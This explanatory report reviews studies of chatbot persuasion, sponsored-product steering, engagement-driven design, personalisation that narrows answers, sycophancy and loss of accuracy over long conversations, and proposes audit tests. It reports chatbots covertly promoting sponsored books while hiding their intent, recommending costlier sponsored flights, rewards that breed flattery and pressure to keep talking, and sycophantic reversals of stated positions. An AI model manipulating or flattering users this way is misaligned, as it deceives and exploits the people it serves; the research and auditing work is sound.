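Companies also have commercial reasons to steer users deliberately. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

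The detection score below measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
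| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference on its own. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and was similar for all five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The warning and labels reduced the increase by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the intention to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive but harder to detect.

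The hidden promotion was manipulation as defined here, because the chatbot concealed its purpose. The labelled version is closer to ordinary advertising, although it was almost as effective. Neither version necessarily left people with a worse book, because the sponsored titles were chosen at random. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no reliable differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, this share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and barely changed in the search group.

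The cost to the user is clearer when the sponsored product is more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. The paper then tested four short requests that users could add to counter the nudge. The most effective one reduced sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But users who don't suspect promotion have no reason to add one.

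Companies may also be reluctant to disclose advertising. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

### Designs that prolong use

A service that sells advertising or subscriptions may also gain from keeping people talking. If its developers reward a model for long sessions or frequent visits, the model may learn to flatter, hold back part of an answer or end every reply with a question, even if the developers intend no manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a feedback loop in which a system puts too much weight on comfort or agreement when selecting what to present, and the user's response then strengthens the pattern.

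The reward may not serve the company either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* warns that the affectionate goodbyes might please users at first but lead them to use the service less over time. A developer should therefore check how the reward has changed the model's behaviour and not assume that a higher score means a better product.

A simple test is to have users tell the model that they have what they need and are leaving. Testers can then compare its replies before and after training, counting how often it raises a new subject, expresses disappointment or hints at something important it has not yet mentioned. Emotional dependence takes weeks to measure, but this test can reveal before release whether the model pressures users to stay.

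### Does knowing the user make an AI more persuasive?

A chatbot can manipulate people without having a profile of them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a profile makes an opponent more persuasive. In their experiment, 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a side. They gave half of the opponents the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and instructed GPT-4 to use these details to be more convincing.

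Compared with debates between two people without personal data, debates against GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. If two such debates differed in how far they moved people, the one with personalised GPT-4 would be more persuasive 64.4% of the time, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. Neither GPT-4 without the data nor human opponents with it differed significantly from human opponents without it.

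This comparison changes both the type of opponent and the information it has. Measuring the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that this result came from a calculation error. The correct estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so personal data may have helped GPT-4 considerably or not at all.

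*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more precise estimate of how much personalisation adds to political persuasion. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: putting a participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuning on personalised conversations, and using a reward model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and none added more than one point in any experiment.

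| Change | Additional shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | +0.43 pp |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | +1.59 pp |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | +2.29 pp |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model (two open models) | +2.32 pp |
| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 pp |

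The reward model added less to commercial models, about 0.6 points. The most persuasive conversations were dense with information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to use facts. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A political campaign would therefore gain more from a model that produces many plausible claims than from a database of voters, and fact-checking might catch more of the harm than privacy audits.

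The small average effect does not rule out a large effect on a few people. If personal data moved 2% of people by 20 points and everyone else by nothing, the average would be 0.4 points. The study does not show that this happened.

Simulations give a misleading picture of how much a person's profile helps a model persuade them. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that showing models a simulated person's profile improved their persuasion scores by an average of 18.24%. But a language model was playing each person from that same profile, so the persuader could read the instructions that determined how the simulated person would respond, and no profile of a real person is nearly that complete.

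### Donations and investments

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested tailoring by having Americans divide a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading an appeal for each charity. Some appeals were generic, some matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were written for someone with the opposite characteristics.

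In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones, while mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, participants gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus to matched appeals, 11.1% to generic ones and 11.0% to mismatched ones. The gain was about a quarter of a cent per appeal. Both experiments used the same AI-written appeals, but the human writers in the second were members of the public writing for people like themselves. A chatbot that tailors its appeal to a wrong guess about the user may do worse than one that makes no guess.

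Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which pessimistic chatbots worsened people's moods, and people in a worse mood then donated more. A charity using such a chatbot would be exploiting a weakness in its donors without having profiled them, even though the money went to a good cause.

Rahman and colleagues' own stock-ranking experiment found a larger effect. With tailored arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without tailoring. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced. Yet they did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy, and they were no keener to use it again, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the change in their decisions.

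People who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, but judged its advice less correct. Beginner and intermediate investors felt more influenced than advanced ones. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Tailoring did not have a reliably greater effect on less experienced investors. The experiment shows that the AI influenced people, but not that it harmed them, because the stocks had no correct order and nobody invested any money.

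Profiles may eventually include signals that users do not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Their opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). But the chatbot also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions when it had the signals. Its more assertive manner may explain the result. The sample was also very small.

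### What could reconcile the results

After the correction, the debate experiment no longer conflicts with the political study. Its wide interval is compatible with a small effect like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

The stock experiment is harder to reconcile with a small effect, but its main outcome may explain part of the gap, because a small change of mind can reverse the order of two stocks that someone considers nearly equal. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, from 0 to 100. On that scale, their preference for the AI's top choice over its bottom choice grew by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 without. Both versions were persuasive, but tailoring added almost nothing on this measure, which is the closest to the one in the political study.

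How much a profile helps probably also depends on the decision. Someone's income and plans are good reasons to prefer one investment over another, but they have less bearing on whether a political claim is true. The instructions also differed, since the stock experiment required every tailored reply to mention a concrete fact about the participant's life, which is more forceful than just giving a model a profile.

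Finally, some studies do not isolate the effect of tailoring. Meguellati and colleagues found that people chose AI-written advertisements matched to their personality about as often as ones by human experts (51.1% to 48.9%), but preferred the AI's advertisements when both used general techniques such as appeals to authority (59.1% to 40.9%). Because these tests compared AI with human writers, they do not show whether a tailored advertisement works better than a generic one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders, but results varied widely between studies.

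The best current estimate is that giving an AI a profile of the user adds little to its power to change political opinions. A profile may add more when the personal facts in it are relevant to the user's choice.

### When tailored argument helps

Tailoring an argument can also benefit the person who hears it. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalised conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, an effect that lasted two months. If a believer thinks a particular photograph proves a hoax, an AI has to discuss that photograph to give them a reason to change their mind. This kind of tailoring addresses the person's reasons and leaves them free to check the answer.

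According to Rahman and colleagues, an older review of 57 studies found that printed materials tailored to their readers changed health behaviour more than untailored ones. A ban on all personalised persuasion would therefore prevent some useful advice.

However, the 20% reduction measures the effect of the whole conversation, so it does not show how much the tailoring contributed. The same method could also strengthen a false belief. In the political study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and the most persuasive methods produced the least accurate claims. The case for tailored argument therefore depends on checking that the claims are true and that the user knows the AI's goal.

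### What an auditor should measure

An auditor should measure decisions as well as ratings. To test the phone company's assistant, the auditor could ask customers to choose a plan, talk to the assistant and then choose again. The auditor would randomly decide whether the assistant sees each customer's profile, and keep the model and instructions the same. Because past bills show what each plan would have cost, the auditor can count how many people switch to a plan that is worse for them. About 85 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the stock experiment (35.0% versus 59.2%), but detecting a smaller difference would take many more people.

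The auditor should also report results separately for people who may be easier to exploit, such as those who are recently bereaved, in debt or new to the subject. It is better to recruit from these groups directly, because a random sample would need about 8,500 customers to include 170 members of a group that makes up 2% of them. Exposing vulnerable people to possible manipulation would be unethical where the consequences are serious. In those cases, simulated users can help find harmful replies, and experiments with volunteers can use low-stakes choices.

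The simulated users should reveal their vulnerability in different ways, some of them only after several turns. If an auditor finds no harmful replies in 60 independent conversations with a group, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5%. If the auditor examines 20 groups, about one will show a statistically significant difference by chance even if the assistant treats everyone alike, so any alarming result needs a second test with new users.

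Finally, the auditor needs to know the system's aims, so the company should disclose the assistant's instructions, the rewards used in training and any payments for promoting products. Rahman and colleagues recommend that users should also be able to see which outcome an AI is promoting, whose interest it serves and how their personal information shaped the argument. Disclosure lets people examine the influence, but the book experiment suggests that many will follow the recommendation anyway, so the auditor should compare users' decisions with and without the disclosure.

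An auditor can also test the aims directly by changing which plan the instructions favour and asking the widower's question again. His needs are the same, so if the recommendation changes, the company's interest is determining it, and the disclosure he sees should include this.

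## Testing for narrowed information and views

An assistant can limit what people learn by leaving things out, even when it isn't trying to persuade them of anything. Suppose a bookkeeper asks how to earn extra money at weekends. An assistant that knows her job might suggest doing other people's accounts and tax returns, but never mention renting out her spare room. Every suggestion is sensible, so she has no reason to suspect that the reply is incomplete. Similarly, an assistant that knows her politics could give her only the arguments she already accepts.

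### The filter-bubble debate

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, argued in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* that personalised search results and news feeds would cut people off from ideas that challenge them. He had asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. One friend's first page of results featured the uprising prominently, while another's had no links about it.

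Informal checks gave conflicting results. The journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people with different politics run the same political searches, and their results barely differed. In 2018 DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, had 87 people search Google for the same terms at the same moment, and most saw a unique set of results. Google replied that results usually differ for reasons other than personalisation. The differences persisted in private browsing mode, which fits that explanation.

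Larger studies found some filtering, but also that people do much of it themselves. Researchers at Facebook estimated that its algorithm reduced opposing political content by 5% in conservatives' feeds and 8% in liberals' feeds. Their own choices made conservatives 17% less likely to click on such content, and liberals 6% less likely. Critics objected that outsiders could not check the data. An analysis of 50,000 regular news readers in 2013 found that search and social media added to political separation, but that people did most of their reading by going straight to their preferred news sites.

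Filtering what people see may not change what they think, either. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube affected which videos people watched but hardly changed their opinions, at least in the short term. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro also noted that political division in the United States was greatest among the oldest Americans, who used social media least. The strong version of Pariser's claim therefore has little support, and the evidence better fits a weaker version in which algorithms add somewhat to the selection people already make.

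### What changes in a conversation

People who click only on search results they agree with still see the other headlines, but chatbot users can't see what the chatbot leaves out of its single answer. Links to sources do little to solve this. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports experiments on chat-based search in which participants opened an average of 0.43 links per session.

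The user's wording also has more influence, because people write fuller messages to a chatbot, and these often reveal what they hope to hear. One participant researching student debt began by calling American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy". A model may respond to such a message as if its premise were true.

A composed answer could also widen what people see by summarising an opposing article they would never have opened. To find out which effect is stronger, a tester has to compare what an answer contains with what it could have contained.

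### Counting the missing options

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a test called PRISK that makes this comparison. For narrowing, it works as follows:

1. Models answer 100 open-ended requests for advice for each of 50 user profiles.
2. A language model extracts every distinct option from the answers to a question and merges duplicates, which leaves about 20 options per question.
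3. A language model judges which of these options would be useful to each user.
4. The researchers generate 20 replies for each user and question, and check which options they include.

If V is the full set of options, A the options useful to the user and C the options in the reply, two of the measures are

coverage rate = |C| / |V|

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|.

In an invented example, there are 20 ways to earn extra money, and 12 of them would suit the bookkeeper.

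| | Reply without her profile | Reply with her profile |
|---|---|---|
| Options included | 12 | 6 |
| Useful options included | 9 | 6 |
| Coverage rate | 12/20 = 60% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Useful-item recall | 9/12 = 75% | 6/12 = 50% |

Her profile halves the coverage rate, partly because the tailored reply drops three unsuitable options, such as moving furniture, which is an improvement. The loss is the fall in recall. But recall doesn't measure depth, and six clearly explained options may help her more than nine that are only named. A developer can distinguish narrowing from brevity by requesting the same number of options with and without the profile.

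The third measure, the attribute exclusion rate, shows whether replies omit an option more often for one group than for others. For each group, the tester finds the share of its users for whom the option was useful but absent, then subtracts the same share among everyone else. Suppose consulting would be useful to all 50 users. If the replies omit it for 14 of the 20 with a health condition (70%) and 9 of the 30 without one (30%), the rate is 40 percentage points.

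### What PRISK found

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba with no user information, with a user profile, with retrieved memories, and with both a profile and memories. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, gender, job, health and emotional state. The memories were invented conversations on subjects related to the question, but written so that they would not help to answer it.

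PRISK also tests for irrelevant personalisation, with factual questions, and for sycophancy. The sycophancy test includes posts by people who had behaved badly and requests to assess a philosopher whose school of thought the user liked or disliked. A language model scored these replies, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Information about the user | Avoiding irrelevant details | Useful-item recall | Resisting sycophancy |
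|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.3% | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5% | 30.9 |
| Memories | 95.4 | 55.0% | 67.3 |
| Profile and memories | 54.0 | 39.6% | 25.3 |

The profile caused most of the harm. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a retired police officer that GDP measures an economy's health much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. Memories rarely caused this kind of intrusion, but they reduced the number of useful options. In the sycophancy test, the models closely followed the preferences in the profile. When the researchers reversed a user's stated preference, 94.8% of the replies also reversed their position. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49 even without any information about the user.

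Wang and colleagues summarise these results as an "average degradation" of 45.9% for irrelevance, 41.7% for narrowing and 61.7% for sycophancy. These are percentage-point differences between the first and last rows of the table. For narrowing, recall fell from 81.3% to 39.6%, so the replies lost about half of the useful options they would otherwise have included. The irrelevance figure is a drop of just under two steps on the judge's five-point scale, so it cannot be compared directly with the loss of recall.

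The loss had little effect on how useful people found the replies. On the narrowing questions, the average usefulness rating was 4.6 out of 5 without user information and 4.3 with both kinds. Raters may not miss an option they were never shown, so satisfaction scores are a poor way to detect narrowing.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With a profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.5 points on irrelevance and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 84.4. These figures are also unstable. In a separate check of the same setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 62.5% of the useful options, compared with 30.6% in the main results. A statistical analysis of 200 pairs of users and questions estimated the effect of a profile on recall at 5.5 percentage points, whereas the table implies 38. The direction of the effect is consistent, but PRISK does not reliably estimate how much a particular product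 narrows its answers.

The test was also deliberately hard. The software attached the profile directly to the question, where earlier sycophancy tests found that a profile has the most influence. Few real users have a record that lists their job, illnesses and mood in one place.

### Unequal options by identity

The models omitted some options in line with stereotypes. In a case study, Wang and colleagues asked models about common kinds of side income. For users aged 22 or under, the models favoured online surveys and small digital tasks over professional work. They steered women towards selling crafts and freelance photography, and offered them fewer of the better careers. They were also less likely to mention consulting to users in poor physical health, although it is less physically demanding than many of the alternatives.

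The test used one question with 42 possible answers, so about two significant differences between men and women could be due to chance, and the same applies to age and health. The profiles also differed in many ways at once, so a gap between men and women could partly reflect their jobs. A language model labelled which options were useful, so the test could miss a stereotype that is also reflected in its labels. For example, if the model labels consulting as not useful to women, its absence from the replies they get will not count as an exclusion.

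A developer can isolate the effect of each attribute by changing one at a time. The tester would send the bookkeeper's question 20 times with her profile and 20 times with the same profile changed to describe a man, then compare how often each option appears. People, not a model, should decide beforehand which options should be the same for both. The tester should also repeat the comparison without a profile but with clues to the user's gender, such as a name or a remark.

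### Narrower searching without a profile

A chatbot can narrow a person's search even when it knows nothing about them. In their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues had 115 people research universal health care, student debt or funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants used a search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot with links to its sources, or one without links. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

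For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that supported their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. Part of the gap between the search engine and the chatbots may come from phrasing, because a query such as "student debt forgiveness" counts as neutral even if the person typing it wants only arguments in favour. Participants' opinions and essays were no more one-sided after using the chatbot. But when they later read two new articles, those who had used it more strongly preferred the one they agreed with.

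The second experiment did vary a form of personalisation. It compared neutral chatbots with ones slanted towards or against the participant's view. Its 223 participants included people from the first experiment who had used the neutral chatbot. The excess of supportive queries was 42.9 points with a chatbot that favoured the participant's view and 15.6 with the neutral one. Participants did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Because the researchers built in the slant, the experiment shows how people respond to a tailored stance, but not how often a model given a user's profile adopts one. These 2024 experiments used an early version of GPT-4, and participants made only three or four queries each.

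The best evidence on choices between options comes from an online experiment in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), which asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. Participants used menus and a search box, a chatbot, or the menus and the chatbot together. One in 20 then received either a ticket to their chosen event or money, which gave all participants a reason to choose carefully. None of the systems had a user profile, so the experiment did not test personalisation.

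| | Menus | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Time spent searching | 2.75 min | 3.57 min | 2.91 min |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

The menus showed people that the catalogue contained music, sport, and arts and theatre. Chatbot users had to guess what it contained, and one searched for food events, though there were none. People who used only the chatbot valued their choice significantly less than those who had both tools, but not significantly less than those who had only menus. Newer models did no better than an older one.

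The chatbot did worst among people with no particular event in mind. Those who used it valued their choice about $16 less than similar people with menus and $21 less than those with both tools. But participants described their intentions after the search, so a disappointing search may have affected their answers. People who explored more categories also tended to value their event more, but that could be because keener people explore more. The experiment shows that the interface changed how widely people searched, but does not prove that searching more widely improved their choices.

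### When the model gives way

A user can also argue a chatbot out of the opposing view over several turns. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4o on one of 50 contested topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o began on the opposite side and argued for at least ten minutes. For one group, it also had the participant's demographic details, self-description, general opinions and initial argument. A control group read a fixed statement instead.

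People's opinions moved by 0.87 points on a five-point scale with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. Neither figure differed significantly from the control group's 0.75. The chatbot's stated position moved more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one, mostly towards the user's. On average, it ended closer to neutral without changing sides. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

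Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shift, but their main analysis compares each chatbot with the control group, not with the other chatbot. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the difference between the two chatbots at 0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.62. Personalisation may have made the model give way more easily, but most of the shift happened without it. A developer can test whether a model gives way by having someone repeat a weak argument for ten turns, then asking the model for the best case against it.

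### When tailored messages improve accuracy

Tailoring can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people judged true and false political statements around the time of the 2024 US election. The control group then saw three other people's answers, while the other group saw two people's answers and a message from an AI that knew the correct answer and adapted its argument to the participant's probable taste in news sources and style of reasoning. Participants in both groups could then revise their answers.

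Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale in the group with the AI and by 0.10 points in the control group. When participants picked whose answers to see in the next round, those with the AI chose people with more accurate beliefs. This was true even when the researchers excluded the AI from the calculation.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the control group had no AI. A generic message with the right answer might have worked equally well. The AI was also accurate because the researchers gave it the answer. Still, the result shows that a system can adapt its sources and style to a person while telling them something they did not believe.

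### Widening the answer again

Telling a model to check whether it needs the user's profile is not enough to prevent narrowed answers. When Wang and colleagues had models do this before replying, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its recall of useful items rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. A model that can easily delete a mention of someone's job still cannot restore options it never considered.

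Showing options outside the profile has more support. In the live-events experiment, adding menus to the chatbot led people to search more widely and choose events they valued more. An assistant could end its reply to the bookkeeper by naming other kinds of income, such as renting, selling and teaching. For opinions, adding opposing views is less reliable. When Sharma and colleagues slanted a chatbot against participants' views, the participants wrote somewhat less one-sided essays, but their questions did not change significantly. In a 2018 experiment on Twitter, Republicans who saw posts from the other side became more conservative. Summarising the main positions fairly is a safer default than taking the opposite side.

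Putting an untailored answer beside the tailored one would recover many of the missing options. If the bookkeeper's tailored reply contains six useful suggestions and the untailored one contains nine, with four appearing in both, the two replies together contain 11 of the 12 that suit her. However, the combined reply would be longer, and few people opened source links, which suggests that many would not read a second answer. A button labelled "answer without my profile" would take less space, but only people who suspect that something is missing would press it. The assistant could instead list only the options that the tailored reply left out. An untailored answer has its own biases, so these remedies remove only the narrowing that the profile caused.

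Asking first leaves the decision with the user. The assistant could ask, "Shall I stick to bookkeeping, or include other kinds of work?" The question should name some alternatives, because people cannot ask for what they do not know exists, as the searches for food events showed. Asking every time would be tiresome, and the assistant can apply some limits without asking. If the bookkeeper has said that she cannot lift heavy things, it can leave out furniture removal. It should ask before narrowing its suggestions based on a guess about her tastes, and it should not narrow them at all because of her age or sex.

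None of these experiments tested the three remedies in an assistant that keeps a profile of its user. A developer could randomly assign users to the ordinary tailored reply or to one of the remedies, and record how often they choose an option that the tailored reply would have left out. A month later, the developer could ask whether they are still glad they chose it.

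## Testing whether answers get worse as a conversation grows longer

People rarely give an assistant a whole task in one message. Someone planning a weekend in Lisbon might ask for an itinerary, then mention that her mother uses a wheelchair, and then that they land late on Saturday. The assistant has all the details by the third message, but if it wrote a full plan after the first, it may keep adjusting that plan instead of starting again, and so leave in a steep walking tour. This can happen without any user profile, so a developer who sees a personalised assistant's answers getting worse should run the same conversation with the profile switched off.

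### One task, delivered two ways

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete tasks across several messages. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then gives the other facts in separate messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12.

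Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so it often had several attempts. The researchers used 600 tasks of six kinds: writing code, querying databases, calling other software, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They tested 15 models and ran each task ten times.

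Models scored on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the task arrived in pieces rather than in a single message. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 71% in maths and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Splitting a task over two turns made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable, but splitting it over as many as eight made little further difference. Neither model got worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation correct, whereas the detail about snowballs melting changes the whole answer.

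### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts by comparing repeated runs of the same task. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

These invented scores, out of 100, show how the measures work. In each row, the two highest scores are equal, as are the two lowest, so the 90th percentile is the highest score and the 10th percentile is the lowest.

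| How the task arrived | Scores in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 75, 75, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 88.5 | 100 | 100 − 75 = 25 |
| Several turns | 31, 31, 35, 40, 45, 50, 65, 75, 84, 84 | 54 | 84 | 84 − 31 = 53 |

Laban and colleagues reported that, on average, scores fell by 39%, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They concluded that models can still do most of the tasks but do them far less consistently. Making the models choose their words less randomly hardly helped. Even at the least random setting, the best and worst runs differed by about 30 points.

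Separating aptitude from unreliability is less informative for the four kinds of task scored only as right or wrong. A model that succeeds in two runs out of ten and one that succeeds in eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If success falls from ten runs to six, the whole loss appears as unreliability. Developers should therefore report the plain success rate as well.

### Results for newer models

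The 39% figure describes models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a third, tested newer models. A scripted user revealed details, revised them (from New York to Brooklyn, for example) or switched to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking one). Each kind of change happened twice in a conversation. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy.

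| What the user did | Maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole task at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Revealed details | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Revised details | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switched task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing details, the change most similar to the 2025 test, lowered GPT-5.5's scores by only three to six points on three of the tasks, but by 19 points in document search. Small differences may be due to chance, since the test used only 50 software problems and 100 to 200 questions for each of the other tasks. With all three changes applied, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 98% to 82% in maths but only from 86% to 84% in software repair.

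These results suggest that 39% is too high for recent models, but part of the difference comes from the tests used. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on four of the original kinds of task. The model's average score fell from over 90% to 48.5%. In maths it lost 25 points on this test but 16 on the one by Tack and colleagues, even though their test included revisions and switches.

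*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) added document retrieval to the test. It split questions whose answers depend on several documents across multiple turns, and software searched for documents at every turn. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4, scored 11.7% lower on average than when they received each question in a single message. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 lost 0.7, so a developer cannot infer from a model's single-message score how much that score will fall in conversation.

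Handa and Azad also checked how much of the loss came from rewording. Averaged over their seven search methods, listing the pieces of the question in one message lowered the score by about 5.8 points compared with the original question, and spreading them over several turns raised it by about 0.6. The search software's loss here therefore came from the rewording. The models also had trouble combining evidence. Even when the software found every relevant document for both versions, the conversational version scored 11.6 points lower.

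Some benchmarks report falling scores without using the same task in both conditions. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) found that the best of nine AI agents completed 69.6% of individual requests but only 39.8% of three-request conversations. An agent with a steady 69.6% chance of success would complete all three requests only 34% of the time (0.696³), so the lower figure is not evidence of decline. All nine agents scored lower on both follow-up requests than on the first, but later requests may be harder. Later questions may also be harder in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), in which GPT-5's score on real patients' questions fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question.

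*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) avoids this difficulty by rechecking what a model had already got right. Over eight rounds of changes to a program, something that had worked earlier stopped working in 40% to 73% of tasks. The six models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o. None of the studies described here covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

### Why answers get worse

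One explanation is that models answer too early and then build on their guesses. In Laban and colleagues' code and maths tasks, models scored an average of 31 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they first did so in the last fifth. The researchers did not control when models answered, so harder tasks or weaker models could account for some of the gap. The explanation also fits the finding that correct programs were 27% longer when they came out of a conversation, as if models kept adding to old code rather than rewriting it.

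Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what the user means and what the model assumes. They say a model fills gaps with what an average user would want, then treats the user's next message as approval of its guess. They argue that larger models would not help because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That is true only early on. By the last turn of this test the user has supplied every detail, and models do well when given the same details all at once. The simulated users also never objected to a wrong guess, though the woman going to Lisbon probably would if the plan required her mother to climb a flight of steps.

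To test their account, they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%. Among other rules, the second model had to use only what the user had said and ignore the assistant's replies. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing those replies, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of understanding the user better.

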